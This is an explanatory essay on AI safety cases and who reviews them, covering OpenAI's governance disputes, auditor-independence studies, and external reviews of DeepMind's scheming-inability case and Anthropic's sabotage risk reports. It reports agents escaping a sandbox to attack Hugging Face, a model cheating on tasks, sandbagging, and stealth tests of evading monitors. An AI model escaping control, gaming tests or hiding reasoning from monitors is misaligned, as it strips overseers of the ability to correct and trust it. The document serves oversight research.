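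The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, much as a safety case should. OpenAI takes account of the advisory group's recommendations and, "as available and appropriate", input from outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the policy rules out deployment until OpenAI has reduced it. But whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, which gives the people making it a lot of discretion.

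Under the training guidelines, the Safety and Security Committee has access to the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The senior managers' veto is stronger than a recommendation that leadership can reject, but its effect depends on who holds it. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July, and Jain held the job by September. Axios lists several other departures, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment.

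OpenAI has also moved some responsibility for safety closer to the people who build its models. According to Tom's Guide, safety staff who work with the developers can catch problems before important choices are made, but a separate team is better able to push back when the developers want to release something. A safety case needs both, because the evidence has to be built in early and then judged by someone else who is willing to reject it.

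Two disputes in October raised doubts about how welcome such objections are. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, and that it relied on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerged. In The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. The events of that summer give both sides some support. The two training pauses came after models had already escaped, which is the pattern Robinson criticised, but OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it. Robinson thought the remedy had to be more fundamental than particular rules. thezvi agreed in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*,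 arguing that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the board and its safety bodies, they warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute matters for safety cases because whoever writes the dissent has to believe that a frank one won't damage their career.

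### What outsiders can check

Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. The public can see when the company announced a pause and what reasons it gave, but not the safety cases, the dissents or a record of how often leadership has rejected the advisory group's advice.

Under the new guidelines, OpenAI is supposed to publish the conclusions of its investigation after a serious incident, while safety cases go to the board committee and the auditors. The public will therefore hear more about incidents than about failed arguments. If the chief scientist vetoes a run because its safety case is weak, the public may see only that a model is released a month late. The absence of known failed arguments is therefore weak evidence about the period since OpenAI introduced the safety case process, though it is better evidence about August, when there was probably no such process.

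OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors and describes their work as complementing its safety cases, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that one of them, METR, will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the assessors' access was too narrow.

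### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents. Even if we accept the company's word, the reason could have been a test result, a failed argument, a general wish to slow down, or something commercial, so we can't count the delay as a decision that a safety case changed.

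Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developer's intentions. The outside team that reviewed it could not tell whether it had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. With OpenAI the problem is almost the reverse, because we know about several decisions but have no published argument behind them.

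### What the researchers expected

AI safety researchers disagree about how much safety cases can achieve. Joshua Clymer expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking by the people who write them. He gives the example of a fault too rare for a developer to see in testing, but common enough to appear once millions of people use the model. He found that trying to write a full safety case forced him to consider such problems and how to deal with them. He also thinks that publishing the cases is currently more work than it is worth.

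Ryan Greenblatt is more doubtful. He worries that people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good, but that bad results "wouldn't actually change anyone's actions". He also fears that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Similarly, Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers across the field spend far too much time on scenarios with enough political will for expensive and inconvenient safety measures.

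OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed danger, and it also suspended work on Astra, which was more costly. Both decisions count against the most pessimistic reading of Greenblatt. But Greenblatt also thought companies were unlikely to slow down on their own merely because they could not make a high-assurance safety case, and so far he looks right. OpenAI slowed down because of particular dangers it had observed, and it resumed its largest run in August without claiming to have a complete argument that its models were safe. A month later, it was still describing safety cases as something to aspire to.

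Shlegeris's view is harder to test. OpenAI accepted considerable delays in 2026, more than he might have expected from a company under so much competition. But it seems to have been willing to do so largely because of the Hugging Face attack, and that willingness may fade if the next year passes without another serious incident. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as damaging to its competitive position and complained that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI may therefore be less willing to pause next time unless its rivals have to do the same.

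Clymer's claim could be true even if there is no public evidence for it. An engineer who notices a gap while writing the argument will fix it, and no pause or cancelled release will follow. To test the claim, somebody would have to compare the plans for a training run before and after the team wrote its safety case, and ask the engineers why they made each change. OpenAI's dissent procedure could provide some of this evidence if the company kept the objections and the replies. It might also help with Greenblatt's worry about motivated reasoning, since at least one person would be assigned to argue that the run was unsafe.

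## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

OpenAI's guidelines assign a member of staff to argue against each training run, but that person works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. An outside reviewer solves only part of the problem, because the developer usually chooses the reviewer and decides whether to invite them back. Evidence from other fields shows that ties like these can change what reviewers report. The evidence is strongest for pollution auditors, whose measurements someone else can repeat. It is weaker and more mixed for financial auditors, whose work is closer to reviewing a safety case.

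### Six ties to check

It is more useful to break a reviewer's independence into parts that an outsider can check one by one than to call any reviewer from a separate organisation independent, as people tend to do. QinetiQ was separate from BAE and still approved the Nimrod safety case without reading it.

| Question | How the tie can weaken a review | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The developer can pick one known to be lenient | The list of candidates, and who made the choice |
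| Who pays? | The fee may depend on the result, or be too low to cover the work | The size and source of the fee, and the date it was set |
| Who can end the contract? | A reviewer who objects may lose the next review | The terms for dismissal and renewal |
| What other business do the two have? | A harsh review may cost the reviewer a larger contract | All income from the developer, and any shares in it |
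| Where will the reviewer's staff work next? | Staff may not want to offend a future employer | Recent moves in both directions, and any waiting period |
| Does the reviewer share the producer's assumptions? | Both may overlook the same gap | The reviewer's background, and past disagreements with the developer |

A reviewer who takes no money from AI companies can still have other ties to them. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It has also disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reviewers may also own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors will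 come from these companies and may be unable to sell their stock for some time after they leave.

Shared assumptions are the hardest tie between reviewer and developer to check, and no contract can remove them. Two researchers who learned the same methods in the same few laboratories may both accept a weak step in an argument, even if neither has a financial reason to.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

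The best experiment on this question took place in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

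Normally each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Gujarat already had rules to stop auditors from getting too close to the plants. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

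The researchers randomly picked about half of the plants for a different arrangement, with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
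- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also took repeat readings at some plants that had kept the usual arrangement. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A reading in that range let a plant pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

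Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of their particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules than at the plants that had hired them directly. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

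About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this gap comes from a few extreme readings at the other plants. Capping these readings reduced the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

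Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because owners expected the regulator to act on honest reports only when pollution was far above the limit. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

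### Which change did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. We therefore don't know how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or pay for accuracy.

They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the money without measuring anything. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when somebody checks the readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year, but it jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, unless something else changed at the same time.

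An Italian reform comes closer to separating the effect of selection from that of pay. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. From December 2012, the government replaced each auditor at the end of their term with one drawn at random from a public list. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 municipalities, which the change reached at different times. National rules kept auditors' fees within narrow bands before and after the reform, so changes in pay cannot explain the results.

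Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or less. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and improved their net budget surplus by 8%, largely by collecting property tax that people had been evading.

The possibility of reappointment seems to have mattered. Even under the old system, a town could not dismiss its auditors mid-term without proving misconduct, but it could refuse them a second term. Vannutelli found larger improvements in towns whose last chosen auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. She treats this evidence as suggestive. She also measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. Italian auditors also advise on the budget, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

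### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

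While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

This small average offers limited reassurance because S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality. A reviewer paid by an AI developer might likewise be frank about a minor model but lenient about the flagship, where the fee and the pressure are greatest.

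The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, and investors can have their own reasons to want a particular rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so these investors benefit from a generous rating too. Changing who pays can therefore change the source of the bias without removing it. A government that badly wants its AI companies to beat foreign ones might not be a neutral payer either.

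Ownership can matter as well as fees. Between 2001 and 2010, two shareholders together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these shareholders had important investments.

### Mixed results from financial audit

Companies normally choose their own financial auditors. In South Korea the regulator sometimes chooses them instead, which should make the country a good place to test whether it matters who chooses. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions.

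*Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) reports that companies with designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' own estimates and so is easy to inflate. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in periods with and without a designated auditor and found no improvement in accruals, audit hours or the auditors' willingness to qualify their opinions. They question whether letting clients hire and fire auditors threatens independence.

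Korea has since extended designation through a system introduced in 2019, in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim link the designated years to better financial reporting. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) found that quality rose during designation and fell once it ended. But designated auditors did better than freely chosen auditors of the same tenure only when they also put in more work. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that a Korean Accounting Association study for the regulator found no clear improvement from the wider reforms.

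Korea's reform was weaker than Gujarat's in one way, because the audited company still paid the auditor. Its effect is also harder to study. The Gujarat researchers could send someone to measure the smoke again, but nobody has a true set of accounts to compare with the published ones. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures such as accruals, which vary even when nobody is manipulating the accounts. The conflicting results could mean that who chooses the auditor matters little in financial audit, or that these measures are too crude to show the effect.

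Familiarity may also improve a review. US rules require the partner who leads a company's audit to step down after a set number of years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a fresh look. In *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang and Li found limited evidence that serious errors became more likely after a change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was fairly new to the client. These results count against frequent rotation, but they don't show that the client should choose the reviewer, because the new partner comes from the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

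Reputation should also limit bias, because an audit is of little use to a client if nobody believes the auditor. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms. But they note that in the United States, reporting in such markets has not stayed reliable without regulation. Arthur Andersen was among the best-known auditors in the world when it overlooked the fraud at Enron, which also paid it millions for consulting.

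### From measurements to arguments

The 80% drop in false reports by pollution auditors in Gujarat is weak evidence of how much a similar reform would improve AI reviews. Those auditors compared a known quantity with a fixed limit, whereas the reviewer of an AI safety case has to decide whether an argument holds, and two competent, honest reviewers may disagree.

Reviewers are probably pulled towards the client, as auditors are. The pull may be stronger for reviewers because they can soften a judgement without noticing, whereas an auditor who changes a number knows it is false. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working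 for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Murrie told Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court* that the participants afterwards thought other kinds of expert were the ones prone to bias.

Standard scoring instruments constrained these experts' judgements. AI reviewers have much less to constrain theirs, so they may be more easily biased towards the client.

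Repeat checks would only partly work for safety cases, because a second team can rerun a capability test and compare the scores but cannot measure whether an inference is sound. A regulator could instead insert a few serious errors into a practice safety case and pay reviewers partly according to how many they find. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. This method would be better at catching laziness than at catching shared assumptions, because the people planting the errors can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

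Random assignment needs many interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and Italy has more than 150,000 accountants qualified to audit. Far fewer organisations can review a frontier model, so a reviewer who offends a developer is likely to deal with it again soon. Expertise is also scarce. In another version of her abstract, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better where auditors had more expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and knowing the subject. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years, which gives the auditor time to learn the client's business without giving the client a say in the choice.

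### Paying AI reviewers from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each large company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors after a fixed period and set minimum standards for them. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

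Koivula and Tlaie compare the amount with what large US companies pay for financial audits, but they do not estimate what a review would cost. If one specialist cost $500,000 a year including computing, a figure invented here for illustration, $10 million would pay for 20 people for a year, which seems enough to examine a few safety cases closely. Having a second team repeat one review in five, the rate of repeat checks in Gujarat, would add about a fifth to the cost.

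Under the fund, developers would no longer choose reviewers, pay them directly or decide whether to renew their contracts. The fund would do less to stop reviewers being influenced by the prospect of jobs at developers or by assumptions they share with them. It would also depend on voluntary contributions from companies, and Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money. A developer that disliked its reviewers could therefore threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would need legislation.

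A common fund does not give reviewers enough time with a model either. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, one fewer than agreed. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

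A government could also copy Italy and let the developer keep paying while a public body chooses the reviewer and fixes the fee in advance. This would be simpler to set up than a fund, but Korea's experience suggests that developers would complain about the fees. The average audit fee for a listed Korean company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Designation was not the only cause, because required audit hours also increased.

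In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including some of the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300. But people who lose control over their reviewers may try to get it back even when a reform works. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities used budget negotiations with the national government to regain the right to choose the heads of their audit boards.

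## What can an outside reviewer find in an AI developer's safety case?

Six reviewers working only from published documents found that a Google DeepMind safety case relied on a doubtful premise and on tests that showed less than they seemed to. They could not tell whether DeepMind had better evidence in private. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's reports with access to confidential material, could answer some such questions and found a mistake that no outsider would have noticed. All of these reviews came out after the models were in use, which was too late to stop the releases, though they could still improve the documents.

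### Looking for support

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, even when they are honest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. An engineer with a spare afternoon can run another test on a safeguard that has always worked, or try to think of a way round it. The test will almost certainly add evidence to the safety case, whereas trying to think of a way round the safeguard may add nothing or reveal a problem.

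The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is not safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* follows this advice, citing her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, and calls it a powerful way to counter the bias of whoever wrote the case. Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI researchers, but he would rather they gathered evidence about the risks, including evidence of danger, than wrote safety cases.

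The forensic experts scored the same files differently depending on who they thought had hired them, which suggests that taking a side changes people's judgement. This applies to reviewers too. A reviewer who sets out to find faults will probably find some in any safety case, so we need to ask whether those faults could change the conclusion.

### DeepMind's argument and how the team reviewed it

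DeepMind's 2025 safety case claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it is running in. It then cited five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument explicitly, publishing the tests and listing some of the weaknesses itself.

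The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

The reviewers began by reading the case separately and writing down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. Then they checked its scope: what the claim covered, which system it was about, and where people would use that system. They drew a model of the system, looked for ways it could cause severe harm, and developed four of these in detail. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument, listed its defeaters (specific doubts which, if true, would undermine a claim or a piece of evidence), and criticised each other's lists. The team also weighed the test results and finally wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying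 on the safety case.

The reviewers' notes from their first reading already included many of the problems they later documented, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. A few experienced people might therefore find much of what is wrong with a case within days, though working out how much each fault matters takes longer.

The model of the system was particularly useful. It had eleven components, including the software that assembles the prompt, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model itself. The other components matter because a language model that can't work out where it is running may not need to if the surrounding software puts that information in its prompt.

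### Does a saboteur need exceptional stealth?

DeepMind justified the first step of its argument by comparing the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill at hiding its actions. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in the paper.

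The reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without any skill at concealment. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the normal checks failed, so the harm happened without anyone needing to hide anything.

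CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was too small to count as severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and let everyone take it for a mistake. That would require enough stealth to get one plausible change past a code reviewer, and ordinary programmers get faulty changes past reviewers by accident. The prospect of getting caught afterwards might deter an employee, but not necessarily a model.

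The reviewers' appendix also mentions Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorised bets that lost it billions of euros. This case is closer to DeepMind's scenario because the trader hid the bets deliberately, but it is a less clear counter-example because he may have been unusually good at hiding them.

This shows that DeepMind could not simply assume that exceptional stealth was necessary, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. If moderate stealth is enough, a test showing that the model is worse than the best humans is not enough to establish that it is safe. DeepMind had noted that AI agents might act faster than people and get weaker oversight, but it had not resolved these doubts. The reviewers suggested that it either lower the threshold for stealth or show that its oversight of AI agents would be at least as strong as its oversight of staff.

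In one of the reviewers' scenarios, which doesn't depend on stealth, a researcher testing an AI agent in a sandbox mistakenly gives it powerful credentials and open internet access, and the agent uses them to establish itself outside the company's control. The reviewers published this less than three months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. That incident differed from the scenario in its details, and because it happened at another company, it doesn't show how likely the scenario was at DeepMind. But it suggests that reviewers should study how people will use a model as well as what the model can do.

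### Eleven tests or three?

The reviewers also asked how much DeepMind's test results proved. A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A model without situational awareness would fail the tests, but a model with it might also fail because it gave up too easily, used its tools badly or failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests posed essentially the same problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests.

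An example with invented numbers shows why the number of independent failures matters. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails each test 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures raise the odds to about 86 to 1, a probability of 99%, while three raise them only to 3.4 to 1, or 77%. If a model with situational awareness would always fail on purpose, the failures don't support the claim that the model lacks it.

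The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. In one, the model had to hide evidence of what it had done, and in the other, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Two other tests were weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected, though the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

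Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave their ratings in words because numbers would have been highly subjective.

### What the reviewers did not have

The reviewers worked from DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the documentation for the model. They lacked:

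- a statement of which decision the safety case supported
- a description of the whole system, including its tools, memory and monitors
- details of who would use the model and how DeepMind would oversee it ("internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or Google's roughly 185,000 employees)
- the threat modelling that DeepMind cited as evidence
- a log of hazards, targets for reducing them and an estimate of the remaining risk
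- measurable conditions under which the safety case would expire

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review reports no reply to the criticisms.

This makes it hard to judge how serious the gaps are. DeepMind may have kept a hazard log private, or may never have written one. The paper may also have been exploratory research, in which case the reviewers applied a stricter standard than it was written to meet. They recognised this possibility but chose to judge the paper as support for a release, which seems reasonable because DeepMind had cited the safety case in the model's public documentation.

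With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material instead of reconstructing it themselves. They recommend that developers state what evidence would overturn their conclusion and let trusted reviewers run tests and read records of the model's behaviour. If something has to stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument. They also want the company to be the named author instead of individual employees, partly because criticism can be uncomfortable to give and receive. Reviewers should work out the risks for themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

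### Arguing the other side

A long list of defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure which ones matter, whereas a counter-case combines them into an argument. The team's first counter-case was that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The second was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without saying what it consisted of, although people tire of alerts, trust automation too much and can't read everything an AI system produces. The third was that testing the model is not enough without evidence about the company, such as whether anyone retests updated versions, whether the model could tamper with its own tests, and whether anyone can veto a release.

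These counter-cases are arguments that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro wouldn't cause severe harm. They aren't meant to show that it would, which is unnecessary if the developer has the burden of proof.

However, parts of these objections would apply to almost any current AI model. According to the reviewers, systems that could cause severe harm typically have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion. Nobody knows how to demonstrate that through black-box testing, where testers see what a system does but not how it works. If this is the standard, every developer that relies on such tests will fail it, so the objection can't help a decision-maker tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. The finding about the nine similar tests is more useful because DeepMind could fix the problem.

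### What METR learned from access

METR had much more material to review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the full report, a draft of its own internal critique and samples of its test data. METR interviewed key staff, asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic had revised its report in response to some issues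 and explained others to METR directly.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4 could hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably do so on complex tasks, but METR thought simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in the model's written thoughts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the overall conclusion, but was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised that the tests were artificial, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR also found 19 runs in which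 Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

After Anthropic revised this report too, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One was that Anthropic's argument focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, when they might also arise at other stages of training.

Confidential information could raise METR's concerns as well as ease them. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR privately that the experiments had problems with their method, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability itself, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

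### The survey of 16 employees

METR then found a clearer example of how a developer's evidence can lean towards reassurance. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

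METR obtained the questions. One table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged people towards lower estimates. The most reassuring answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Anthropic followed up with the five people who had initially given a different answer, but not with those whose answers were already reassuring. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

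In its March review, METR wrote that all five changed their answers. By April it had learned that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected the company to correct it. Nobody could have found the error from the public report, and METR missed it the first time despite its access.

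METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model having automated a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

If Anthropic's report had been a safety case, this would have been an adverse finding, because the report didn't show what it set out to show. But METR reserves its most serious rating, "critical", for problems that make it significantly disagree with the conclusion, and it gave no such rating in any of these reviews. A decision-maker who looked only for critical issues would miss that the argument had failed.

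Before a release, reviewers also cannot cite months of uneventful public use. METR's reliance on this evidence resembles the belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, but METR treated the record as one piece of evidence among several and disclosed how much its confidence depended on it.

### Risk reports and risk cases

Greenblatt and Joshua Clymer think that AI companies should focus on risk reports for now. In a risk report, a developer states what risks it has found and how large it thinks they are, without having to argue that the system is safe. Greenblatt doubts that companies will write strong safety cases, and thinks gathering information is more useful while people disagree so much about the risks. Clymer adds that risk reports take less work and are easier to get adopted, because they restrict AI development less.

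A company could disclose a large risk in a risk report and still release the model without contradicting itself, which is a weakness of the format. Anthropic's experience also suggests that changing the format does not remove the temptation to reassure readers. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the risk is very low, and one of them includes the survey of 16 employees.

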